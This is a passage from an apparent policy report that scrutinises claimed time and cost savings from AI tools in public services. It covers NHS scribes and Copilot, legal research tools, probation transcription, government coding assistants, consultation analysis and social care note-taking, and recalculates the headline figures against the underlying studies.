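Some of the spread comes from definitions, since the researchers were evidently timing different things. A note took four and a half minutes at UCLA, while documentation took ten minutes a patient in the five-site study. In percentages, Nabla's 9.5% and the five-site study's 10% are almost the same. None of the results is near 47 minutes or an hour. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and newer scribes probably need less correcting.

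### Less exhaustion, with or without the minutes

The trials support a different benefit. Clinicians in Wisconsin scored 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale of exhaustion and disengagement when they had the scribe. This was one of the trial's two main outcomes, and the other, professional fulfilment, rose too little to matter.

At UCLA, doctors using either scribe, DAX Copilot or Nabla, scored nearly three points better than the comparison group on a burnout scale that runs from 10 to 50. DAX users improved as much as Nabla users even though DAX had saved them no measurable time, so their improvement probably did not come from time savings. Lisa Rotenstein, a doctor, told TechTarget that she loves being able to look at her patients without worrying that she is missing a detail.

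The doctors all knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have just received a tool they wanted may answer a wellbeing survey more positively. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the effect. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a smaller study without a randomised comparison, found no significant change in burnout symptoms. Most of its users reported saving hours a week on work outside clinic, while logs showed the heaviest users spending 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. The two figures cover different work, so the logs don't strictly test the users' estimates, but the reported saving was larger than the logged one, as is usual.

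### Errors and billing

UCLA's doctors rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies at 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, close to "occasionally". The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. These ratings cover only the errors that doctors noticed. Reviewers in Wisconsin rated the quality of the notes highly throughout.

Results in emergency departments are mixed. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in which doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's notes with Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. Notes on children were also worse with the AI. NHS hospitals rarely employ human scribes, so they would not lose time in this way. In another study in the review, doctors spent 28% less time on documentation with DAX Copilot, but they chose it for only 11% of patients, mostly less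 urgent ones, whose notes might have been quick to write anyway.

Scribes may also change what hospitals charge. In Wisconsin, the diagnosis codes used for billing became more accurate. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated $167 a month in extra revenue per clinician at the rates paid by Medicare, the American public insurer for older people. Part of that may come from recording visits as more complex, which raises both the hospital's revenue and the insurer's costs. This is a gain for public finances only if the old notes led hospitals to undercharge.

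### Scribes in the NHS

Great Ormond Street Hospital led the best-known NHS evaluation of an AI scribe, which tested TORTUS at nine sites, including a general practice, a mental health trust and the London Ambulance Service. GOSH DRIVE's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results. At five sites, observers used a timing app to record what clinicians did during consultations, first without the scribe and then with it. TORTUS did not change the product during the evaluation, which is an uncommon precaution.

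The median share of a session that clinicians spent talking to, listening to or examining the patient rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. The hospital calls this a 23.5% increase in direct care. Appointments also became 8% shorter, so direct care rose by less in minutes. If an appointment originally lasted 30 minutes, direct care would go from 21 minutes to about 24, an increase of roughly 14%.

These savings were measured, but without a comparison group. At UCLA, nearly half of Nabla's apparent gain disappeared once the researchers subtracted the comparison group's gain. Great Ormond Street had also been working with TORTUS since 2023 in what it calls an innovation collaboration, so its result is an agency claim.

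The figure of 47 minutes saved per shift comes from the emergency department at St George's Hospital, where 24 clinicians took part over six months. Six minutes saved on each of about eight patients gives roughly 47 minutes. GOSH DRIVE describes the six minutes as a cut in documentation time, from 12 minutes to six, but TORTUS labels the same result "time to first documentation". If that means the time until the first note appeared, it measures waiting rather than work, and adding it up across a shift would not show how much time a doctor saved. The 13.4% rise in patients seen per shift avoids this problem, though it could also reflect busier months or changes in staffing.

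Great Ormond Street then scaled the result to all 11,055 full-time-equivalent emergency doctors in England. This gave £176 million a year in documentation savings, £658 million in extra capacity and 9,259 more attendances a day, assuming doctors could reuse 80% of the saved time. The money figures extrapolate one trust's estimated saving for 90 staff. They also appear to value the same minutes in two ways, so adding them would count the time twice.

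The attendance figure comes to 0.84 extra patients per doctor per day, or 80% of about one, so it seems to be based on every doctor working every day of the year. If a full-time doctor works about 220 days a year, the same method would give about 5,600 extra patients a day in total.

The National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds health research in England, is paying for an independent evaluation of AI scribes. Shand and Morris (2026) described the first phase in *Ambient voice technology in health care*. They found that published studies consistently show clinicians spending less time on notes, but rarely track patient outcomes, staff retention or capacity. Studies also define "time in notes" in different ways. The next phase will examine scribes at several NHS sites, including whether they save time.

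### The 43 minutes a day from Copilot

The largest NHS claim concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the civil service also tried. In October 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care announced, in *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, that a trial with more than 30,000 staff had found an average saving of 43 minutes a day, or five weeks a year. The annual figure is correct only if someone saves 43 minutes on all 260 weekdays, with no holidays. Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) pointed out that the savings were self-reported.

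The department added that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month. It did not publish the calculation, but it listed some parts:

| Activity | Monthly number in the NHS | Hours saved a month | Implied saving on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking notes in Teams meetings | Over 1 million | 83,333 | 5 minutes |
| Summarising email chains | Over 10.3 million emails | 271,000 | 95 seconds |
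| Not explained | | 13,200 | |
| Total | | 367,533 | |

The figure of 83,333 hours is a million meetings multiplied by five minutes, not a measurement. The email figure would require staff to save a minute and a half on every email sent in the NHS, including one-line emails, or much more on a few.

The total of 400,000 hours a month also conflicts with the figure of 43 minutes a day. The department based its estimate of money saved on 100,000 users. If they saved 400,000 hours a month, each would save four hours, or about 12 minutes a working day. At 43 minutes a day, they would save about 1.3 million hours a month. The two headline figures agree only if about 30,000 people use Copilot, which is the size of the trial, not a full rollout.

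According to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, which relayed a report in the magazine *Private Eye*, a freedom of information request has since shown that the 43-minute figure came from Accenture, a consultancy that sells Copilot rollouts. Accenture based it on 86 case studies (69 in another part of its report) that the participating organisations had nominated. Its report also contained savings of 33 minutes a day and of four hours a month. Four hours for each of 100,000 users is exactly 400,000 hours, so the department may have announced the highest figure for the individual and based the national total on the lowest, though only the full report could confirm this.

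Office Watch says the real number is 12 minutes a day, partly because a randomised trial at HM Revenue and Customs found a saving of about an hour a week. The four-hour figure doesn't deserve that much confidence, since it comes from the same Accenture report.

In June 2026 the health service announced that 505,000 staff would get Copilot. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* repeated the figure of 43 minutes saved per person per day and stated that a full rollout could save millions of hours a month. The department had written 400,000 hours a month and millions a year, and Microsoft's own announcement also said "every year". NHS England may have recalculated the total for more users, because 505,000 people saving 43 minutes a day would save over six million hours a month.

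The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* reports that the contract is worth about £120 million. It also reports an internal NHS England estimate that the rollout could free the equivalent of 3,600 full-time posts for patient care. If all 505,000 people saved 43 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the total would be about 48,000 posts. The internal estimate amounts to about three minutes per person per day. NHS England may have assumed that little of the saved time would reach patients, or that many licences would go unused.

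## Courts, legal aid and government lawyers

Public money pays for judges and their research staff, prosecutors, public defenders, legal aid lawyers (who represent people who can't afford a lawyer), lawyers who advise government departments, and probation officers (who supervise offenders and write reports for sentencing courts). Most of them spend much of the day reading and writing, so they are obvious customers for AI tools. But the vendors' best-known figures come from surveys and from private law firms, which, unlike public offices, bill by the hour.

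### Hours that lawyers expect to save

In the 2024 edition of an annual survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal research service Westlaw, professionals predicted that AI would free up four hours a week within a year and 12 within five years, according to the company's *AI set to save professionals 12 hours per week by 2029*. Thomson Reuters multiplied the four hours by 48 to 50 working weeks to get up to 200 hours a year. It valued those hours at nearly $100,000 in extra billing for an American lawyer, according to insideHPC's *AI Set to Save Professionals 12 Hours Per Week by 2029* (2024).

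The next survey, in February and March 2025, covered 2,275 professionals, 1,363 of them in legal jobs in firms, companies and government. The figure had risen to five hours a week, which Thomson Reuters' *How AI is transforming the legal profession* gives as about 240 hours a year for each legal professional.

Both figures are forecasts. Respondents to Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2025* (2025) "expect" to save the five hours within the next year. The 2024 respondents had expected to save four hours by about then, so the company could have asked how many they had actually saved, but it promoted a new prediction instead. 2Civility's *AI Usage Could Save U.S. Legal Industry $20 Billion Annually, Survey Finds* wrote that the company had "found" that AI could unlock $20 billion a year, although this was also an expectation.

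The dollar values per hour differ even more than the number of hours. Valuing 200 hours at $100,000 implies $500 an hour, which is what a client might pay. The 2025 report's value of $19,000 per employee works out at about $79 an hour, perhaps because it uses pay instead of fees or includes other professions. Public defenders don't bill clients, so only something like the lower value could apply to them, and even that would not be a cashable saving.

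### A return of 344% for a firm that does not exist

LexisNexis, the other big legal research company, advertises a 344% return over three years on its assistant, Lexis+ AI. The figure comes from *The Total Economic Impact™ Of LexisNexis Lexis+ AI For Large Law Firms* (2025), which LexisNexis commissioned from the consultancy Forrester. Forrester interviewed seven decision-makers at five law firms, combined their experiences into a hypothetical firm with 950 lawyers and 15 research staff, and estimated that firm's return. It based the time savings on what the interviewees said and did not time anyone's work.

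The imaginary firm gains $8.4 million and spends $1.9 million. About $6.2 million of the gain comes from billing clients for junior lawyers' hours that the firm used to write off, and $1.8 million from taking on more client work. Only the remaining $399,000, from research staff each saving 4.5 hours a week, does not depend on clients paying. A public legal office with the same costs and only that last benefit would lose about $1.5 million. This estimate is too harsh because it leaves out the value of its lawyers' time, but it shows that the 344% return does not belong in a public body's business case.

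The LexisNexis press release *Lexis+ AI Fuels $30M Revenue Growth in Law Firms, New Study Finds* calls the study "independent" in its subheading and "commissioned" in its first sentence. Forrester doesn't sell Lexis+ AI, but LexisNexis paid for the study and chose to publish it. LexisNexis' *Large Law Firms Find 344% ROI from Lexis+ AI* (2025) adds that the tool "saved 20K attorney hours by year 3". The same page describes the return as "projected", so the hours are evidently a projection too.

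### Timed trials with law students

Lawyers are expensive to recruit for experiments, so researchers have mostly timed students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned some students to use GPT-4 on realistic legal tasks and graded the work without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 were much faster on every kind of task, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

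In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested two newer tools with 127 students at two American law schools. Vincent AI is a legal product that looks up sources before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons through a problem before answering but had no legal database. The students did six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, assigned at random.

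Vincent AI cut the time taken by 14% to 37%, depending on the task, and o1-preview cut it by 12% to 28%, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Work quality also improved on four of the six tasks.

The trial's best-known figures are larger. An early abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports productivity gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview on five of the six tasks. A later abstract reports 50% to 130% for the two together. Time savings alone can't account for the largest gains, since even a 37% cut in time raises productivity by only 59%. The rest must come from higher marks for the quality of the work. An office with a fixed number of letters to send should plan on the time savings and treat the better letters as a separate benefit.

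AI World (2026) cites this trial and calls the productivity claim "empirically settled". The evidence is good for students using the tools of late 2024 on short tasks, but the students had no opponent looking for mistakes. In Understanding AI's *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, a law firm partner said that litigators seemed slower to adopt AI than corporate lawyers, and suspected this was because the other side exploits any error. Litigators, including prosecutors, public defenders and many legal aid lawyers, therefore check more, which reduces the time they save.

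Schwarcz has since worked on a trial of newer tools with about 100 students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI raised overall performance by nearly 60% and produced better work than earlier models had. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that students who had used AI at the start did better later even without it. That is reassuring for an office worried about its trainees' skills, but better performance does not necessarily mean fewer hours.

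### An hour saved, less the citations

Someone has to check that each case cited in a legal draft exists, supports the argument and is still good law. Vendors once promoted their research tools as free of invented citations. Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested several of these tools at Stanford in *Hallucination-Free?*, counting an answer as wrong if it contained a false statement or relied on a source that did not support it. About 17% of answers from LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI were wrong, as were about 33% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

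Suppose a government lawyer saves an hour on drafting an argument with 12 citations, each from a separate question to the research tool. She spends three minutes checking each citation, and ten minutes replacing each bad one and rewriting the sentence around it. These times are invented, and the 1% row represents a much better tool than those of 2024.

| Wrong answers | Checking | Repairing | Net saving |
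|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 minutes | 1 minute | 23 minutes |
| 17% | 36 minutes | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 33% | 36 minutes | 40 minutes | 16 minutes lost |

The tool breaks even at an error rate of 20%. Cutting the rate from 17% to 1% makes the net saving almost six times as large, so vendors have good reason here to reply that old tests understate new tools. But checking still takes more than half of the original hour, and the lawyer can't safely skip it. If errors are independent, even a 1% error rate leaves at least one bad citation in about one in nine drafts.

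The table slightly understates the tool's savings because it counts all the checking as new work. If her office already spends a minute checking each citation before filing, only 24 of the 36 minutes are extra, and each net saving rises by 12 minutes. A lawyer who finds a case by hand has usually read it too, and the hour the tool removed includes that reading.

Later results on errors are more encouraging. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, students using Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as students with no AI, while o1-preview introduced some. The Stanford test graded the tools' raw answers, whereas students in this trial could remove mistakes before handing in their work. The trial counted any time they spent doing so, so its time savings already account for the checking that students chose to do, though a lawyer who has to sign the document would probably check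 more.

### Legal aid lawyers

The best field evidence from publicly funded lawyers comes from the United States. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 legal aid professionals paid AI tools for one to two months, and 90% reported being more productive. Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* adds that only a quarter reported a medium to high increase, so most of the 90% must have noticed a small gain.

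These savings are self-reported, and there was no comparison group without the AI. Chien and Kim used random selection only to decide which participants got extra help, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, so the trial could test the effect of that help but not of the AI.

Chien and Kim themselves doubt that faster lawyers will do much for people who go without legal help. Low-income Americans lack adequate help with about 90% of their civil legal problems. If legal aid handles the other 10%, making every lawyer 25% more productive would raise its share to 12.5%. Chien and Kim see more potential in tools that legal aid lawyers design for the public to use directly. The benefit of such tools depends on whether they give people good advice, which time savings don't measure.

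Everlaw, which sells software for sorting legal evidence, ran a survey with several partners and found that 74% of legal aid organisations use AI, compared with 37% across the legal profession. LawSites, one of those partners, reported the result in *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025). The survey measured use rather than efficiency, and an overstretched charity might well adopt a free chatbot that saves it very little.

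### Debt cases in Los Angeles

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to real public work. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

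The researchers, mostly at Stanford, built a tool with the court's staff. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to recommend whether a case meets each of seven requirements, and shows quotations from the case file so that the reviewer can check them. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the tool. Students with it were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate.

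The tool saved students 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half per case. That implies they took nearly six minutes a case without the tool and a little over four with it, which is still no faster than the court's staff are now. If court staff sped up by the same percentage, they would save about a minute a case, or some 500 hours a year. That is about a third of one full-time post in the largest trial court in the United States.

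The better argument for the tool is accuracy. The researchers audited 188 judgments the court had granted and found that it should have refused 4% and reduced the amount in 10%. At that rate, 30,000 cases a year would include more than a thousand judgments that the court should have refused, mostly against people who never answered the claim.

But much of the improvement may not require AI. The court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although six had defects serious enough for refusal. Students without the tool caught eight of 11 such cases, and students with it caught nine. The researchers point out that, unlike court staff, all the students had an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes a case. A court could try the checklist first. The tool helped more clearly with claims for too much money, where students using it caught 17 of 18 and those without it caught 11.

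In the study, the tool saved about 30% of the time on requirements that meant searching many pages for a date or an amount. It saved only 7% on one where the evidence was in a known place, and that saving could have been chance. Worledge and colleagues suggest using the tool for tasks where checking an answer is quicker than finding it. Students using the tool caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

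### Ten minutes a meeting in the probation service

The largest rollout in the British justice system is Justice Transcribe, which the Ministry of Justice built to record and summarise probation officers' meetings with offenders. By September 2026 more than 12,000 officers had it, and it had summarised over 1.5 million meetings, according to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.

Agency claims about the time saved by transcription tools in probation have varied widely. After early pilots in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales, the Ministry of Justice advertised a 75% cut in note-taking time. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young et al., 2026) gives the reported cut for Justice Transcribe as 50%. In December 2025 the ministry's top official, Jo Farrar, told MPs that officers she had met spoke "anecdotally" of saving up to a day a week (Public Accounts Committee,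 *Efficiency and resilience of the Probation Service*, transcript, 2025).

The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), first released in February, estimates the total time saved by multiplying the number of meetings by ten minutes, which it calls a "broad operational assumption". The total was 25,000 hours in February, 133,333 in June and 200,000 by the end of July. The ministry counts the meetings, but nobody has published a measurement of the time saved per meeting, and the ministry warns in each release that the total is only illustrative.

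Later statements dropped the warning. Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* (2026) reports that the ministry told Parliament the tool had saved around 130,000 hours, at least mentioning the estimate behind that figure, and later said it had saved more than 160,000. In the government announcement *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, justice secretary David Lammy spoke of "thousands of days" saved.

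The typical officer can't be saving both ten minutes a meeting and a day a week. Between 2 June and 29 July 2026, staff summarised about 400,000 meetings, or roughly four a week for each of 12,000 officers. At ten minutes each, that saves about 40 minutes a week. To save a day, an officer would need to summarise about 45 meetings every week.

The June release also includes a forecast of 450,000 hours saved a year, which the Ministry of Justice says comes from a model based on assumed uptake, meetings and time saved. The service is counting on such savings to cover vacancies it can't fill. The Probation Institute's *Efficiency and resilience of the Probation Service* quotes the MPs' conclusion that the service is short of at least 3,150 of the 15,000 staff it needs to manage sentences. Officials told the committee they aimed to cut workload by 25% by spring 2027, about a third of it through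 digital tools. At 1,600 working hours a year per person, 450,000 hours is about 280 posts, while a third of the shortage is 1,050. Even if the ten-minute figure is right, other tools would have to supply nearly three-quarters of the digital share.

In May 2026 the MPs replied that the ministry's plans for reducing workload lacked detail, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Justice* (2026).

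The service has been misled by untested timings before. Officials admitted at the hearing that until 2023 it had planned its staffing on task times from 2008 or 2009, and new data showed that it had about half the staff it needed for managing sentences. It got the new data by surveying record numbers of staff about how long their tasks took. Because it gave Justice Transcribe to three regions before London, it could have repeated the survey and compared early regions with later ones. This would have been a far better basis for a workforce plan than an assumption.

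Such a comparison might not favour the tool. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that checking the output can add work, and that taking notes by hand may help an officer build a relationship with the person being supervised. Staff do seem to like the tool, giving it an average of 4.7 stars out of five in 63,000 voluntary reviews. This suggests that it relieves them of work they find tiresome, though nobody knows how many minutes that work takes.

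### Court transcripts, prosecutors and departmental lawyers

The same ministry is extending transcription to the courts. A version for judges now covers the entire immigration and asylum tribunal, and courts are piloting another for interviews used to prepare pre-sentence reports. In March 2026 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told Parliament that the ministry had published no estimate of the time saved by transcribing hearings, and that the main aim was more open justice, according to Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026).

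Crown Court transcripts may be one of the few places in the justice system where AI could cut a bill directly, because contractors produce them now. Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records* reports that the courts service is studying whether its in-house tool could meet the required accuracy in less time and for less money. A cheaper transcript would be a cashable saving, minus the cost of checking it. New Law Journal reported that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants the courts to keep the audio so that people can challenge mistakes.

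Published timings of prosecutors and public defenders using these tools are hard to find. Evidence on departmental lawyers is also limited, but the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot evaluation found that its lawyers gained little. The student trials probably apply best to first drafts of routine letters and advice, and least to court filings, where an experienced lawyer is faster to begin with and has to check more.

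A different experiment may matter more for prosecutors, who have to read a great deal before they write. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI that highlighted the relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries on their own saved no time and improved nothing. The Leveson Review, an independent review of the criminal courts in England and Wales, has recommended that police and prosecutors use AI to summarise case files. Prosecutors would still have to check those summaries against the file, although today's are surely better than those of 2024.

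## Coding, consultations and social work: other government tools

It is hard to estimate how long a lawyer would have spent on a letter without AI, but some other government work leaves better evidence. Software teams use systems that log each code change and when a colleague approved it. Departments often pay contractors to sort the responses to a public consultation, so evaluators can compare costs with past bills. Social workers may write an assessment in several sittings, which makes it harder to time, and general office work with a chatbot is harder still. The savings claimed in all four areas are large, but few of the evaluations used the records that could have confirmed them.

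### Fifty-six minutes a day for programmers

A coding assistant suggests code as a developer types and answers questions about the code. From November 2024 to February 2025, the Government Digital Service (GDS) made 2,500 licences available for two such tools, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist, according to its *AI coding assistant trial* (2025). Users reported saving an average of 56 minutes per working day. GDS converted this into 28 days a year, which is correct if a user saves 56 minutes on each of 225 working days.

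The 56 minutes came from surveys, and *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) attributes only 24 of them to creating code and analysis. The evaluators acknowledged that savings reported for different tasks might overlap. For example, a developer who asks the assistant to explain an old function while fixing a bug could count the same ten minutes under both searching and problem solving. If all the other savings overlapped with the 24 minutes, the annual saving would be 12 days instead of 28. The evaluators also warned that respondents might have overestimated their savings, as METR's programmers did when they felt faster but were slower.

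GDS distributed 1,900 licences to more than 50 organisations, but staff redeemed only 1,273 of them, according to its *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025). If each redeemed licence saved 56 minutes and the others saved none, the average saving would be about 38 minutes per licence distributed.

GDS also collected usage data, including daily active users, chat interactions and the share of suggestions that developers accepted. These data can show whether people used the tool, but not how much time it saved. A suggestion counts as accepted even if the developer later rewrites or deletes it.

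Developers used only 15% of the generated code without editing it. The UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* presents this as proof that engineers were careful. It also means that most of the code was either never used or needed editing, which takes time.

Once edited, the code still has to pass tests and a colleague's review before release, and elsewhere AI has raised coding activity much more than releases. The government announced that the trial had enabled developers to "build more tech", but none of the measures GDS listed counted finished changes or releases. Departments could have compared finished changes and releases for teams with and without the assistants. GDS still described its evidence as the "backbone" of future business cases. Users were more cautious. While 65% said they finished tasks faster, only 39% thought their productivity would fall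 if they lost the tool.

### Consult and the F1 score

Consult, a tool built by an in-house government team called the Incubator for AI, sorts responses to public consultations by theme. It first proposes a list of themes for each question, and officials edit the list. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes, and officials can correct the assignments.

The Incubator measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that a human reviewer also chose. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found.

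F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. A perfect match scores 1. A tool can't get a high score by ticking everything. If two of 16 themes are correct, ticking all 16 gives perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.22. The evaluators average the scores across responses.

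*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Consult scored 0.76 in its first live test, a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures with about 2,000 responses. Six officials split the responses between them and corrected the themes that Consult had already ticked. This probably raised the score, because people tend to leave a ticked box alone when the choice is debatable. However, no tool could score 1 on a task where experts disagree. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes only 62% of the time.

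The second live test compared Consult with two groups of experts on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. This is good evidence that Consult sorts responses about as consistently as people do.

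The government also gave a more flattering comparison. Consult matched "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time. But Consult had two chances to match and each group had only one. If a match means choosing exactly the same themes, Consult matched both groups or neither on the 55% of responses where the groups agreed, and at most one group on the other 45%. The 83% figure then implies that Consult matched a single group between 60% and 69% of the time on average, which is still higher than 55%, but by much less.

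Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a tool that sticks to the obvious themes will agree with most people and miss unusual answers. In Scotland, reviewers used the label "Other", for points outside the agreed list, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. This was partly the officials' doing, as they had shortened Consult's first list and later felt that the longer version had covered most of those points.

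Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more to policy than exact counts, and the reviewers' corrections moved most themes by less than one or two places. But on the question they chose as an illustration, the corrections swapped the top two themes, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer. Consult had counted 318 responses for the first theme and 277 for the second, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

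The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, have tested a similar tool using what the department calls a blind evaluation design. This measures agreement better, because reviewers who can't see the tool's answers can't be swayed by them.

#### From accuracy to 75,000 days

On the water review, Consult took about two hours and cost £240 to run, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, so the experts can't have read them all. In Scotland, where officials checked every response, the software logged a median of 23 seconds for each. At that speed, 22 hours covers about 3,400 responses, or 7%, and checking all of them would have taken about 320 hours.

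Much of the saving therefore came from checking only a small part of the results. That is reasonable for a consultation, because policy staff mostly use the totals and a sample can show how often the tool is wrong. The water team also read stakeholder responses in detail by hand. Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking everything, but said they needed more confidence in the tool first.

The government then said that Consult could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, which costs £20 million in staff time. This seems to be the entire current workload. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that the process now costs £20 million, which Consult could "significantly reduce". Counting all of it as a saving leaves no time for checking or for agreeing the themes, which the Scottish officials found so demanding that the evaluators considered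 the process unsustainable. In the government's announcement, the minister, Ian Murray, said the tool could save "hundreds of thousands of pounds", a small fraction of £20 million.

The saving on a single large consultation is still credible. The Incubator says existing methods cost up to £100,000 per consultation and Consult is 400 times cheaper, which implies about £250, close to the £240 of the water review. Adding the 22 hours of checking, at the £267 a day implied by the national figures, brings the cost to about £1,000. That makes Consult 100 times cheaper rather than 400, before counting the work on themes and the cost of building the tool. Where a department would have hired a contractor, the saving could also be cashable. In September 2026, though, the Incubator was not taking new consultations and planned a wider rollout for 2027, so most of the national saving remains a forecast.

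### Transcription in social work

Social workers in many councils use AI tools that record a conversation and draft the case notes. The best known in Britain is Magic Notes, sold by Beam. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 councils used it in early 2025, and that Ealing Council in London had calculated that it cut the time adult social care staff spent on administration by 44% to 50%. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said AI could "almost halve" social workers' paperwork.

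Other councils' figures are just as high. Somerset Council reported a 46% cut after a trial with 20 staff, in which practitioners said they saved about 11 hours a week. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) reports a 63% cut in time spent on assessments and case notes. Swindon at least published before-and-after times, with case notes falling from four hours to one and a half and the assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 35.

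Counting the shorter conversation as a saving is questionable. Some of the 55 minutes may have been pauses for typing, but some could be time that a person in need of care used to spend talking to a social worker, which councils usually buy these tools to protect.

Beam claims an average saving of eight hours a week in its *Service Definition Document* (2026), an entry in a government buying catalogue. In an eight-week pilot in Kent, 29 staff made 366 recordings, according to Beam's *From paperwork to people*, or about 1.6 per person per week. At that rate, each recording would have to save five hours to reach the claimed average. Even at Swindon's two and a half hours per set of notes, the saving would be about four hours a week. Staff may use a tool less while it is new to them, so the claim could still hold for heavy users.

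The most recent evaluation of these tools, in Kent, should have been a chance to time the work. Beam hired the consultancy Unity Insights to evaluate the pilot, but Beam's account of the results, published in April 2026, gives no timed saving. Kent has since given the tool to 1,100 staff, which Beam says will allow it to collect more robust data. Those data would have been easier to collect before the rollout, when most staff could still serve as a comparison group.

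#### Minutes or hours of checking

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in 2025. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, writes that some spent a few minutes checking the AI tool's output and others hours. They had caught serious errors, including false reports that someone had thought of suicide. Most were still enthusiastic, and many said the tool had freed up time. CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, summarises the Institute's findings and adds that some staff skimmed the drafts under extreme time pressure before pasting them into the case system.

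A council's average saving therefore depends on how carefully its staff check drafts, and a council that reports a bigger saving than its neighbour may be checking less. If one social worker reads a draft in five minutes and a colleague takes an hour, the first appears to save 55 minutes more, but some of that saving may come from passing risk on to the person the file is about.

Most of the social workers Parker describes could still decide how to use the time they saved, but the British Association of Social Workers has asked whether that time will simply be filled with bigger caseloads, as some managers had implied. So far, the savings councils expect can be modest. According to CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*, Solihull set a savings target of £50,000 for its full rollout of Magic Notes. That is probably about the cost of one social worker.

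### Office chatbots in Australia and Pennsylvania

Australia's government-wide trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot covered nearly 5,765 licences across 56 agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency, which ran the trial, evaluated it with a consultancy, Nous Group, using surveys, focus groups, interviews and agencies' own evaluations. The agency's *Evaluation findings* reports 1,556 responses to the survey before people used the tool and 831 (about 14% of the number of licences) to the one afterwards.

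The Digital Transformation Agency says in *Methodological limitations* that its sample was big enough to put the reported percentages within five points of the true figures. But a large sample does not correct for people who lost interest in Copilot and stopped answering surveys about it, as nearly half of the first group may have done. Only three questions in the final survey repeated earlier ones, which left little to compare between surveys.

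Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 employees at 14 agencies between March 2024 and March 2025. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports an average saving of 95 minutes a day, based on participants' estimates in an exit survey. Participants also estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day. If both estimates are right and the 95 minutes is a net saving, 35 minutes of work with ChatGPT replaced 130 minutes without it, which would make people almost four times as fast. If participants forgot to subtract the time they spent using ChatGPT, the net saving would be 60 minutes a day.

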